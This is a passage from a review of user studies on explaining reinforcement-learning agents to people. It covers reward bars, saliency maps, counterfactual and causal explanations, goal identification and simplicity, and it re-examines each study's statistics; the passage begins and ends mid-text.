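The researchers marked people's final descriptions of the agent out of 100, with small bonuses and deductions. Full marks required people to say that the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). The published variances imply a gap of about 23 points, or three quarters of a standard deviation.

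This does not establish that both explanations were necessary. Anderson and colleagues report no test of the combination against the bars alone. When they compared everyone who saw bars with everyone who did not, the difference was significant (p = 0.012), but the same comparison for the maps was not (p = 0.086). If scores varied about as much in all four groups, the bars raised scores by roughly 14 points and the maps by 9. With about 30 people per group, a nine-point advantage for the combination over the bars alone would be too small to detect reliably.

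The marking scheme may also have favoured people who saw the bars. A quarter of the marks were for saying that the agent maximises its score, and the tutorial introduced the bars as "the AI's prediction for the score it will receive in the future". Of the 46 people who made this point, 36 had seen bars.

Only eight people noticed that the agent was paranoid, and all eight had seen bars. This is better evidence that the bars taught people something, because the tutorial did not reveal the paranoia. Of the 15 people who mentioned that the agent became reckless when it was about to die, 10 had seen maps. The maps may have helped them notice this, but half of all participants had seen maps, so a split of 10 to 5 could easily be chance.

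In the control group, people with more experience of strategy games tended to give better descriptions (a correlation of 0.44). This was not the case among people who saw the bars (−0.02 with bars alone and −0.19 with both explanations). The bars may have partly made up for a lack of experience.

### Predicting its next move

No format was best for prediction overall. At decisions 6, 9 and 11, the group with both explanations had the lowest accuracy and the control group had the highest. Anderson and colleagues take this as a sign that the combined explanation overwhelmed people. However, if the explanations made no difference, each of the four groups would come last at three or four of the 14 decisions by chance. The combined group also came first at decisions 10 and 12, though it did no better there than random guessing (25%).

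Decision 6 shows how a better understanding could lead to a worse prediction. The agent attacked the enemy with the least health. One person in the control group predicted this correctly, reasoning that the target had "the lowest health of all of the enemy objects". A person who had seen both explanations expected the agent to attack a healthier enemy. The agent generally prefers healthier enemies, and the marking scheme for the descriptions gave credit for saying so, but this decision was an exception.

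The bars did seem to help at the three decisions that involved enemy tanks. The agent ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy, but people often expected it to defend a friendly city by attacking the tank that threatened it. None of the six types of reward concerned tanks, so people could discover from the bars that the agent ignored them. Both groups with bars predicted these three decisions better than either group without them. At decision 4, for instance, 13 of the 19 people who were right had seen bars.

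People with both explanations relied mostly on the bars. They often predicted a move by imagining how its explanation would look, and 91% of the explanations they imagined involved only the bars. The bars may also have drawn attention away from the game. People who saw only bars mentioned the current map in an average of 9.1 of their 14 predictions, compared with 11.6 in the control group.

### The cost in mental effort

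Anderson and colleagues measured load with the NASA Task Load Index, the questionnaire also used in the racing study. People who saw bars, with or without maps, reported mental demand about half a standard deviation higher than people who saw only maps (p = 0.007). This is good evidence that bars are more demanding than maps, but it does not show that the combination is more demanding than bars alone.

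The researchers' main evidence about the combination concerns time pressure. They reasoned that if two explanations simply add their demands together, the rating for the combined group should be

$$\hat{\mu}_{\text{both}} = \mu_{\text{maps}} + \mu_{\text{bars}} - \mu_{\text{control}}$$

The actual rating was higher than predicted (t = 2.29, p = 0.015), so they concluded that the combined explanation had a disproportionate cost. The reported p-value is one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. A bigger problem is that the test appears to treat the predicted rating as exact, but it comes from three groups of about 30 people, each with its own sampling error. Allowing for this would roughly double the standard error and reduce t to about 1.2, which is not significant.

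The combined group also had up to four times as many maps to study as the group with maps alone, in the same eight minutes per decision (twelve for the first). Some people in the combined group complained that the display was confusing. Because the number of maps differed, the experiment cannot separate the drawbacks of having two kinds of explanation from those of having too many maps.

Single explanations do not always increase load. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* found no significant difference in load between people who received spoken or written explanations from an AI teammate and people who received none. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people worked with software that recommends which settings to try next. They rated the task as less mentally demanding when they received explanations.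 Among those whose explanations were rules, the rating fell from 64.1 to 59.4 out of 100. Practice may account for some of the drop, since the comparison was with an earlier phase of the same task.

### Showing what the agent gave up

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) provides the strongest evidence for combining explanations. Its agents drove on a simulated motorway and earned different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the rightmost lane. Participants had to work out which of two rewards each agent prioritised.

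One explanation was a video of a *counterfactual outcome*, which is what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The program made the agent take its second-best action once, then let it drive normally for seven more steps. The video showed this alternative drive alongside the real one. The other explanation was a set of reward bars. Amitai and colleagues say the video answers "what if?" and the bars answer "why?".

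People saw four scenes per agent, chosen because the two drives ended in situations with very different values to the agent. In the first study, each of 115 people saw one format throughout. In the second, each of 49 people saw all three kinds of explanation, with a different agent for each. These are the average shares of correct answers:

| Explanation | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes only | 0.31 | not tested |
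| Counterfactual outcomes | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Both | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The combination was significantly better than either part alone in both studies (p < 0.001). In study 2, people always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped them, but study 1 did not have this problem and found a similar advantage.

The scores for the separate explanations are surprisingly low. If people had only two possible answers, guessing would score 0.5, and only the combination would do better than that. But Amitai and colleagues write that each explanation alone did better than chance, which is possible only if people had another option, such as saying that the agent had no preference.

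The combined group also received more than the two separate explanations put together, because it saw bars for the alternative action as well as the one the agent chose. People with bars alone saw them only for the chosen action. In the tank example, someone who saw only the column for the big fort would notice that the largest entry, 100, was for destroying enemy forts, and might conclude that this was why the agent chose it. The second column shows that the small fort offered even more destruction, and that harm to friends decided the choice. Some of the improvement in the motorway studies may therefore come from the extra bars rather than from the video. A group with both sets of bars but no video would have shown how much.

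The combination helped people most, but in study 2, 26 of the 49 participants (53%) ranked it last, and 28 (57%) ranked the video alone first. One participant called the combination "too confusing". Amitai and colleagues suspect mental overload but did not measure it. In study 1, people who saw only the scenes had the lowest score but gave the highest average satisfaction rating (5.4 out of 7), although the differences in satisfaction were not significant. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), which the next section discusses, also found that people's own ratings were a poor guide to how well they did.

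### Choosing scenes and adding maps

A global explanation of an agent can be a short video summary of its behaviour. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested whether saliency maps improve such summaries. They showed 133 people three agents that had learned to play Pacman with different priorities. Half saw scenes picked at random from the agents' games, and the others saw important scenes, in which the agent's best action had a much higher estimated return than its second-best. Within each half, some also saw saliency maps as green highlights on the video.

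| Task | Random scenes | Random scenes and maps | Important scenes | Important scenes and maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the objects that mattered to the agent (points) | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Picking the better of two agents (share correct) | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |

Showing important scenes made a clear difference on the first task, with or without maps. Adding maps to important scenes made almost no difference on either task. With random scenes, maps may have made the first task harder. Huber and colleagues tested only whether maps raised the score, which gave p = 0.965. A test of whether maps lowered it, which they had not planned, would give about 0.035.

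The maps were more promising when people described the agents' strategies in writing. Among people who saw important scenes, the average score was 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without (p = 0.088). People with maps more often realised that the agent relied most on the area around Pacman. Scenes alone could not reveal this, because an agent's movements do not show which part of the screen it relies on.

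In an extended abstract published the following year, Huber and colleagues suggest that the maps did not help more because highlights are hard to follow in a moving video and people without training did not know how to interpret them. One participant was unsure whether it was better for an AI to look around the board or to focus on a small area. People who saw maps did not mention them in most of their justifications.

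Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the maps with reward bars and asked people to identify agents' priorities in a motorway game (127 people) and Pacman (159 people). This time the local explanation was more useful. People did better with bars in both games, whether they saw important or random scenes. Important scenes helped only in Pacman, and only without bars. Across all the agents, bars with important scenes were not significantly better than bars with random ones.

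There was a possible exception when an agent's priorities were close together. For an agent that earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people shown bars and important scenes were right 55% of the time, compared with 44% for people shown bars and random scenes. The confidence intervals overlap considerably, so the difference needs further testing before it can be relied on.

### What the second explanation has to add

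No one seems to have repeated the tank or motorway experiments exactly. The closest recent test of a combination is by Shefin, Le and colleagues (2024), in *xSRL*. Their agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker interfered with its actions. Some participants saw two numbers for particular moments, the reward the agent expected and the risk. Others saw a diagram of the whole policy, with groups of situations joined by the agent's likely actions. A third group saw the diagram with the numbers added. Each format had 90 participants, who answered questions about what the agent would do, why it acted and whether it would succeed:

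| Explanation | Agent without protection | Agent with a safety mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Diagram | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Diagram and numbers | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Shefin and colleagues conclude that the combination was the most effective. It clearly did better than the numbers alone, but its only advantage over the diagram alone was 3.7 percentage points for protected agents. That is 10 more correct answers out of 270, which could easily be chance. (A separate table gives a much lower score for the diagram with one of the protected agents, 40.2%, but this is probably a misprint, since 30 people answering three questions each cannot produce that percentage.)

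Across these experiments, a second explanation helped most when the first left out information people needed for the task. Bars for a single action do not show what the agent gave up by choosing it, and in the motorway studies by Amitai and colleagues the combination supplied that comparison. In the studies by Septon and colleagues, the bars already came close to showing the agent's priorities directly, so better scenes could add little. Whether a second explanation helps can therefore depend on the question people have to answer. In Pacman, saliency maps did not help people pick out the objects that mattered, but they may have helped them describe how the agent used those objects.

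The added information also has to be in a form that people can use. If a map shows that the agent attended to an object, but not whether the object's influence was positive or negative, an untrained viewer has to guess how the agent judged it. This may be why people who had both maps and bars in the tank game mostly used the bars, whose signs and sizes they could read directly.

Anderson and colleagues recommend letting people call up explanations when they want them, and Amitai and colleagues suggest revealing the parts gradually. Either could reduce overload, but the motorway results suggest that leaving the choice entirely to users is risky. Most participants ranked the video alone first, but with it they got only about 40% of the answers right.

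## Predicting an agent's next action or goal from its explanation

Combining two kinds of explanation did not reliably help people predict moves in the tank game, but explanations of causes and rewards have improved predictions in other games. In most of these studies, people predict the agent's next action rather than its goal. An explanation that helps with one task may be almost useless for the other.

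### Cause and effect in StarCraft II

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) explains the actions of an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game about building a base and destroying the enemy's. The agent's four actions are building supply depots, building barracks, training marines (soldiers) and attacking. People could ask why it took one action or did not take another.

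The answers come from an *action influence model*, a graph of cause and effect in which each arrow is tied to an action. For example, supply depots and barracks affect the number of soldiers only when the agent trains marines. The arrows end at the quantities that bring reward, the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed. The researchers drew the arrows by hand, and a program learned the size of each effect from the agent's stored transitions.

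To answer a why-question, the program follows the arrows from the action to the reward. If the chain is long, it keeps only the first and last links, so the answer contains an immediate reason and a final goal. The chain for building a supply depot is short enough to keep whole. Depots allow more soldiers, and soldiers destroy enemy units and buildings.

The program answers a why-not question by comparing the actual situation with one that would have favoured the other action. Suppose the agent has one supply depot and two barracks, and builds another depot. Someone asks why it did not build barracks. The conditions that would have favoured barracks include three depots, and only the number of depots differs from the actual situation. The program therefore answers that building a depot is more desirable because it brings more depots, and the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.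 This answer leaves out the numbers one and three, so a person learns that depots take priority but not when the agent will switch to barracks.

### Prediction, satisfaction and trust

The researchers divided 120 people into four groups of 30. One group only watched the game. Another was also told which quantity an action was likely to increase, but not how that related to a goal. The other two received causal explanations, either in the form described above or with the actions broken into smaller steps. After watching five short clips and asking as many questions as they liked, people predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct answer earned two points and "I don't know" earned one.

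| Explanation | Average score (out of 16) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.53 | 53% |
| Quantity the action increases | 8.97 | 56% |
| Causal, with smaller steps | 10.20 | 63% |
| Causal | 10.90 | 68% |

People made significantly better predictions with the simpler causal explanations than with no explanation (p = 0.006) or with explanations that only named the quantity (p = 0.034). The version with smaller steps did not differ significantly from any other condition. Knowing an action's immediate effect apparently helped little unless people also knew what the effect was for.

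On a five-point scale, people rated the simpler causal explanations 0.7 to 1.0 points higher for completeness, satisfaction and sufficient detail than explanations that only named a quantity. Compared with the group that only watched, the difference was significant only for sufficient detail. Ratings of understanding did not differ significantly in either comparison, although the predictions did.

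Trust did not differ significantly between groups. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction to develop trust, or that the agent was "simply not a trustworthy" player. If the agent was untrustworthy, a good explanation should not have raised trust.

### Naming the action that becomes possible

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up, began with 240 explanations that 30 people wrote about the StarCraft II agent. The writers often mentioned a later action that the current one makes possible, such as building barracks in order to train soldiers. The researchers called this a *distal* action and added it to the causal explanations.

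Suppose the agent trains a marine and someone asks why it did not build barracks. The causal answer is that training a marine brings more soldiers, which helps destroy the enemy. The distal answer adds that the agent has fewer than the optimal 18 units and that training a marine makes an attack possible. The number 18 comes from a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no tests that imitates the agent's policy. The original model represented the game without the policy, so it could show why an action was a good idea but not why the agent chose it.

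Ninety people each went through three scenarios, with a different kind of explanation in each. In the first two, they predicted the agent's next action. In the third, person and agent built structures on separate parts of a map, and people had to choose the action of their own that would best support the agent. Each percentage in the table comes from 30 people who answered four questions:

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
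|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together | 46% | 50% | 81% |

(The paper also prints 50% for causal explanations in the first scenario, but its test results fit 53%.)

Distal explanations did significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but significantly better than causal explanations only when people had to build with the agent. The gain over causal explanations was 31 points in that scenario and 7 and 9 points in the other two. In a rough calculation that treats all the answers as independent, the difference between that gain and the other two is about three standard errors, so it is probably not just chance.

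A teammate has to know what the agent will need later, and a distal explanation adds this information. However, the building scenario also had its own map, actions and goal, so the larger gain may not be due only to the type of question. The distal explanations also contained thresholds, which the researchers did not test separately from the later actions.

### Which reward attracted or repelled the agent

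Both StarCraft methods need someone to draw a causal graph first. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by training an extra model, called an influence predictor, for each source of reward. The idea resembles the reward bars in the tank game, but the agent itself stays unchanged. For a source $c$, the predictor learns

$$U_c(s,a) = |r_c| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s',a')$$

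where $r_c$ is the reward from that source alone. The formula ignores the reward's sign, so it measures how strong an influence is and not whether it is good or bad. Suppose an obstacle carries a penalty of 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the value in the first experiment. Stepping onto the obstacle has an influence of 1. A move that leaves the agent one step away from it has an influence of 0.5, and a move that leaves it two steps away has 0.25. Because the formula takes the maximum, it reflects how quickly the agent could reach the obstacle, even if it never would.

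When someone asks why the agent did not go down, the program simulates both routes and compares the influences along them. A typical answer is that the lower route passes through regions influenced by the dangerous blue obstacles, and that going up "feels safer". That phrase comes from a template and is not evidence that the agent feels anything.

In the first experiment, 81 people predicted whether an agent would go up or down to reach a green square in each of three small grids. In the first grid, the researchers chose which objects were dangerous after each person's prediction, so that everyone's first answer was wrong. The same objects stayed dangerous in the other two grids. One group received experiential explanations. Another saw a map of the agent's expected return at every position, a third saw the average expected return for each route (such as 9.84 for up and 9.66 for down), and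 the last saw only which way the agent went.

| Explanation | Second grid correct | Third grid correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Average return for each route | 81% | 81% | 67% |
| Map of expected returns | 79% | 79% | 63% |
| None | 75% | 70% | 55% |

Only the difference between experiential explanations and no explanation was significant. Each group had about 20 people, so 86% is 18 of 21 people and 55% is 11 of 20.

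The second experiment used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The agent, named Jade, had to collect materials and make tools to reach a diamond. To keep people from relying on what they knew about such games, the researchers changed the pictures, showing trees as rocks, zombies as ducks and coal as a lizard. An experiential explanation listed what Jade would prioritize after its choice and what it would have had to deal with after the alternative.

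The 96 participants made one prediction before they saw an explanation and one afterwards:

| Explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 41% | 72% |
| Expected return for each option | 28% | 28% |
| None | 38% | 34% |

People with experiential explanations were also much better at ranking the influences on the agent by importance. The effect is large, but the test was close to the content of the explanation. The explanation listed Jade's next priorities, and the correct prediction was the option with the strongest influence. It therefore revealed part of the answer, as Gyevnar and Towers warn can happen, but not all of it, since more than a quarter of the group still chose wrongly.

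One participant answered every question correctly, and so could predict what the agent, Jade, would do, but still complained of not knowing its goal.

### Four Ms. Pacman agents with different goals

Towers, Du and colleagues tested people's knowledge of goals directly in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward:

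| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each pill or ghost |
| Survive | +0.5 for each step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each step alive |

Few human players would have the last goal, but the researchers included it because a developer looking for faults must also be able to recognise irrational behaviour.

In each question, the 100 participants saw a game situation and an explanation of one agent's decision, then chose the agent's goal from the four possible goals. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind. Random guesses would be right 25% of the time.

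| Explanation | Correct | Correct when "very confident" | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards for the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Statement of the next action | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

The video was the only explanation that let people identify each of the four goals more accurately than chance. Their accuracy ranged from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating pills and ghosts. They often mistook the first goal for the second, probably because agents with these goals move in similar ways.

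Seeing an agent's expected rewards helped people identify only one goal. In 50.5% of cases, they recognised the agent that was trying to lose a life, since only that agent expected negative rewards, but they did little better than chance on the others. Expected rewards could in principle distinguish those too, because an agent that receives 0.5 at every step has steadier rewards than one that receives 1 for an occasional ghost. But people had to connect the pattern of rewards to the rule that produced it, and many found this format difficult.

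With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. For example, people most often mistook the agent that was trying to lose a life for one that was eating dots. They evidently had ideas about which objects should matter for each goal, but the agents' networks relied on different objects.

Each person answered only four questions per format, and several said that the explanations or the task confused them. The agents also sometimes played badly, which may have hidden their goals. The study had no group without an explanation, so the comparison with chance does not show how much people could have worked out from the picture of the game alone.

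### Why one move reveals little about a goal

Agents with different goals can make the same move. Suppose there are dots and an energy pill to Ms. Pacman's left and a ghost to the right. An agent eating dots, one seeking the pill and one trying to survive would probably all go left, so someone who hears "left" still has three possible goals to choose from. Someone who hears "right" can identify the goal, because only an agent trying to lose a life would go that way.

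If the four goals are equally common, the best accuracy anyone could reach from the next action is

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_a \max_g P(a \mid g)$$

where $P(a \mid g)$ is the probability that the agent with goal $g$ takes action $a$ in that situation. If each agent always makes the same move there, this is the number of different moves divided by four. In the example there are two, so even a person who knew all four policies perfectly would be right only half the time. If all four agents made the same move, nobody could beat 25%.

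A video shows a series of moves. The three agents that went left may soon separate, with one clearing a row of dots, another chasing ghosts and the third avoiding them. This makes more of the goals distinguishable, which may be why the video did best even though it gave no reasons for the agent's actions. The video and the statement of the next action both showed how the agent was acting, and differed mainly in that the video covered more behaviour.

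Some people seemed to reason about which goals fitted a move. Correct answers took longer than wrong ones when people saw only the next action, but not with the other formats. People also preferred some goals regardless of the evidence. With the next-action format, they chose "survive" 144 times in 400 and "eat energy pills and ghosts" only 59 times, although each was right 100 times. Much of the format's 46.5% accuracy on the survival goal may come from a preference for "survive".

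*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) scores actions and intentions separately. In its example, a rescue worker moves south to get closer to a room with rubble. An explanation that predicts the same move but gives an unexplored room as the reason is right about the action and wrong about the intention. The user study for *ReShap* (2026) still tests only the next action. People see a game situation with a readable version of the agent's policy and infer what the agent will do. This shows whether they can apply the policy, but not whether they understand its purpose.

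### "When", "why not" and "what" for a team of robots

Predicting what a team will do is harder, because several agents act at once and none of them sees everything. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) presents a program that answers three kinds of question about such teams. The program compares many simulated runs. Because the order of some tasks is uncertain, it separates conditions that must hold from those that only may matter.

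They tested the new method with 21 people and a simulated search-and-rescue team of four robots. Each person also used an older method, which explained each robot separately and listed only definite conditions. People answered two questions of each kind with each method. The effect size in the table is the average gain from the new method divided by the spread of individual gains.

| Question | Example of an answer | Effect size |
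|---|---|---|
| When do robots 2 and 4 do task C? | Task A must come first, and task B may have to. | 2.16 |
| Why don't they do task C when only task A is complete? | Task B may have to come first. | 2.96 |
| What happens after task C? | Tasks D and E follow, and task B may too. | 2.69 |

All three gains were significant (p ≤ 0.01) and very large. Each came from comparing the new and old methods of answering the same kind of question. Each kind of explanation also had its own test, so the gains do not show that why-not explanations are the best kind.

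The tests also gave users of the new method an advantage. In one published example, people had to select every task that could follow a robot's check of the stairs. The new method's explanation listed those tasks, including an uncertain one. The older method left out uncertain tasks, so its users could not have known about that one. The result is good evidence that people can use information about uncertainty when they have it, but weaker evidence that they understood the team well enough to predict events the explanation did not mention.

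### Feeling informed and being right

In the Ms. Pacman study, people rated their understanding of the agent's goal almost as highly with the next action (3.50) as with the video (3.56), but identified it correctly far less often. Explanations using expected rewards ranked second for accuracy but last on every rating. For most of the explanations, Towers and colleagues found no correlation between these ratings and accuracy. A sentence like "It will go left" is easy to understand, and people may have confused this with understanding the goal.

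Confidence predicted accuracy better for some formats than for others. With the video format, accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. With the next-action format, the "very confident" answers were less accurate than chance, although there were only 48 of them.

People in Madumal and colleagues' study also seem to have been overconfident. When the researchers left out the point for "I don't know", the average scores changed so little that people must have given this answer only about six times in 960 predictions. Answering "I don't know" was worth as much as being right half the time, and people without explanations were right only 53% of the time.

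Other studies have found a similar gap outside reinforcement learning. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied how often an AI system's explanations were correct. 59% of people agreed that they understood how the system worked when all the explanations were correct, and 37% still agreed when only 55% of them were. Five ratings correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but only weakly with accuracy at predicting the system's decisions (0.24 at most), so the ratings seem to measure a general impression of the explanation. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people were satisfied even with placebic explanations, which look like explanations but add no useful information.

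An explanation can also help people perform better without raising most of their ratings of it. In a separate study by Boggess and colleagues, 20 people answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with a new kind of summary and 3.10 with an older one. They knew their scores before they rated the summaries, yet they rated the new one higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness. The Crafter players with experiential explanations also made much better predictions, but most of their ratings did not differ significantly from those of the other groups.

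Ratings and performance sometimes agree. When people built structures with the StarCraft agent, 42% gave distal explanations the top rating for understanding, compared with 19% for causal ones, and they also made much better choices with distal explanations. *CausalXRL* (2026) claims that people found its explanations highly effective, based on ratings that averaged 4.63 out of 5 for understanding and 4.00 for being able to anticipate the agents' moves. The second rating doesn't measure whether people could correctly predict those moves, and all six of the paper's averages are consistent with a group of just eight people.

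### Does the best format depend on the question?

How much an explanation helps people probably depends on whether they have to predict the agent's next action or its goal, although none of these studies gave two groups the same explanations and asked one for the action and the other for the goal. A statement of the next action makes that action trivial to predict, but in the Ms. Pacman study, people given such statements predicted the goal at close to chance level.

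The other evidence comes from within single studies. People could identify one goal out of four from expected rewards. Distal explanations had a clear advantage over causal ones only when people had to plan their own part of a shared task.

The results also suggest that people need different information for different tasks. To predict an agent's next action in a new situation, they need to know what it is drawn to or avoids, or what its actions lead to. The causal and experiential explanations supplied this. To recognise a goal, people may need to see enough behaviour to rule out the alternatives. To work with an agent, it helps to know what its current action will make possible. A why-explanation can help people predict actions and work with an agent, but they recognised goals best from a video that gave no reasons.

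In a fair comparison, people would read explanations of the Ms. Pacman agents in one set of situations and be tested in another, so they couldn't simply repeat a stated action. Some people would predict an agent's next action, and others would identify its goal. Another group would get no explanations, to measure how much people could infer from the game itself.

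## When shorter or simpler explanations help people

An explanation can contain everything a person needs and still fail because it takes too long to absorb. Designers often simplify such explanations. This seems to work when people can infer the omitted details from the rest, or when those details would not change what they do. It can backfire when people later meet a case that the simple version left out. The evidence is hard to compare because "simple" has several meanings.

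### Five ways to simplify one explanation

The delivery robot in a study by Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, loses 1 point for every step and 3 for crossing mud, and gains 3.5 for recharging its battery. Suppose it meets a patch of mud that it could avoid by taking four extra steps. There is no charging station on the dry route, so the robot drives through the mud. Its designers could explain this in full or simplify the explanation in five ways:

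| Version | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Full | The robot crossed the mud because mud costs it 3 points, the dry route would have cost four extra steps at 1 point each, and that route had no charging station. |
| Fewer causes | The robot crossed the mud because the dry route was four steps longer. |
| Fewer words | Mud 3, detour 4, no charger. |
| Fewer concepts | The robot puts up with mud if going around takes much longer, unless it can recharge on the way. |
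| Coarser detail | The robot took the best route. |
| Easy cases first | (A demonstration in which the robot avoids mud by taking two extra steps, followed by this one.) |

The shortest full version is hard to understand for anyone who does not know the scoring, and the version without points is longer. The coarse version is true of every route the robot takes, so it doesn't help people predict which one it will choose. Mentioning only the length of the detour is accurate here but misleading elsewhere. For example, if the dry route had a charging station, the detour would lower the robot's score by only 0.5 points overall, and the robot would take it. Putting easy cases first removes no information, and resembles the "simplicity" rule that Sovrano and colleagues used to order an agent's replays.

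### Why people like simple explanations

Psychologists have mostly studied explanations with fewer causes. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. One disease could have caused both symptoms, or two other diseases could have caused one each. When students weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease.

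That is a sensible choice if all three diseases are equally rare. Lombrozo therefore told 144 students how many aliens had each disease. The students took these numbers into account, but they chose the pair of diseases as often as the single disease only when the pair was about four times as probable. Even when the pair was ten times as probable, over a third of students still chose the single disease. In another experiment, participants no longer preferred the simpler explanation when the numbers left no doubt that the complex one was more probable.

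A complex explanation can also fit the evidence better. In an example from Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, a plane crashes because of either a failed landing system ($A$) or failures of both the wings and the engine ($B$ and $C$). If each failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and they are independent, the single failure is 1,000 times as probable to begin with. But suppose black smoke came from the engine before the crash. If the double failure always leads to both smoke and a crash, and the landing system failure does so once in 10,000 times, then

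$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B,C \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B,C)} \cdot \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B,C)} = 1{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 0.1$$

where $E$ is the evidence. The complex explanation is now ten times as probable.

Johnson and colleagues found that people use rough versions of both parts of this calculation. Participants judged an imaginary creature more likely to have one disease than two, but judged a creature with two diseases more likely to show both symptoms. Their preference for single causes was weaker when the diseases did not always produce their symptoms, and weaker for social events than for physical ones.

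According to *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, people prefer explanations with fewer *unexplained* causes, regardless of the total number. A long chain of events can therefore seem simple if it starts from a single cause. In three studies from *Inside Ockham's Razor* (summarised by Neuroscience News), 982 participants tended to ignore the absence of other causes. If this also holds for explanations of agents' behaviour, a designer cannot assume that people will take in "no charging station" just because the explanation mentions it.

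People may prefer simple explanations because they like efficiency in general. Seven experiments by Friedman and colleagues with 2,820 people, described in Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions*, found similar preferences for simple methods whether people judged them as explanations of an outcome or as ways to produce it.

A robot's designer usually knows why it acted and has to decide how much to mention. All of these studies measure which explanations people find satisfying or probable, so the findings are a better guide to what users will like than to what will help them predict the robot.

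### Describing a policy by its difference from a known one

An explanation can be shorter if it builds on what a person already knows. For example, a manufacturer could describe a new delivery robot as behaving like last year's model except near charging stations. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested whether such *contrastive* explanations help people predict an agent's actions.

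Participants first memorised the policy of Alice, a player in a maze of 20 by 20 squares. Alice moves up if her vertical position is below 10 and down otherwise, and stays put if an obstacle is in the way. Participants then saw a decision tree for a different agent and predicted its move from a marked square. The tree was either complete, with every branch ending in an action, or contrastive, with some branches ending in "same as Alice", so that participants had to work out Alice's move themselves.

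Both kinds of tree were either small, with four or five endpoints, or large, with nine or ten. Of the 87 participants, 51 passed the practice questions. Each answered four questions with complete trees and four with contrastive ones.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster to use | Rated easier | Accuracy (complete / contrastive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference (p = 0.052) | Complete | 86% / 80% |
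| Small | Large | Complete (p = 0.004) | Complete | 83% / 72% |
| Large | Large | Complete (p < 0.001) | No significant difference | 90% / 80% |
| Large | Small | No significant difference (p = 0.68) | No significant difference | 84% / 92% |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. When the two trees were the same size, referring to Alice added work and brought no benefit. Halving the size of the contrastive tree seems to have roughly offset this extra work. Narayanan and colleagues expect contrastive explanations to do better when the complete tree is too large to follow, but they did not test this.

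People were no less accurate with large complete trees than with small ones, perhaps because a reader follows only one branch. Doubling the number of endpoints adds about two yes-or-no questions to that branch, so a large explanation can be easier to use than its total size suggests.

The participants had learned Alice's policy only minutes earlier. People might find it easier to use a contrast with something they know well, such as their own way of driving. The policies were also randomly generated rules with no purpose, so people could not fill gaps with common sense.

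A contrast may be more useful when someone wants to know how two things differ. Narayanan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Amitai and Amir in which people were more successful at choosing the better of two agents when they saw a summary of the agents' disagreements than when they saw a complete summary of each agent.

### The same policy as a tree, text or program

Designers can also try to make an explanation easier to read without removing anything. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) gave 231 people the policy of a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The policy came from a collection that people had specified by hand, so the car had not learned it.

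Each person saw the policy in one of four formats: a decision tree, a basic text, a simplified text with plainer wording and indentation, or a program made of if-else statements. All four contained the same rules. People predicted the car's next moves in four short videos, first without the explanation and then with it, and rated their confidence each time. Their score was

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_{a,i}\,\delta_{a,i} - \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_{b,i}\,\delta_{b,i}$$

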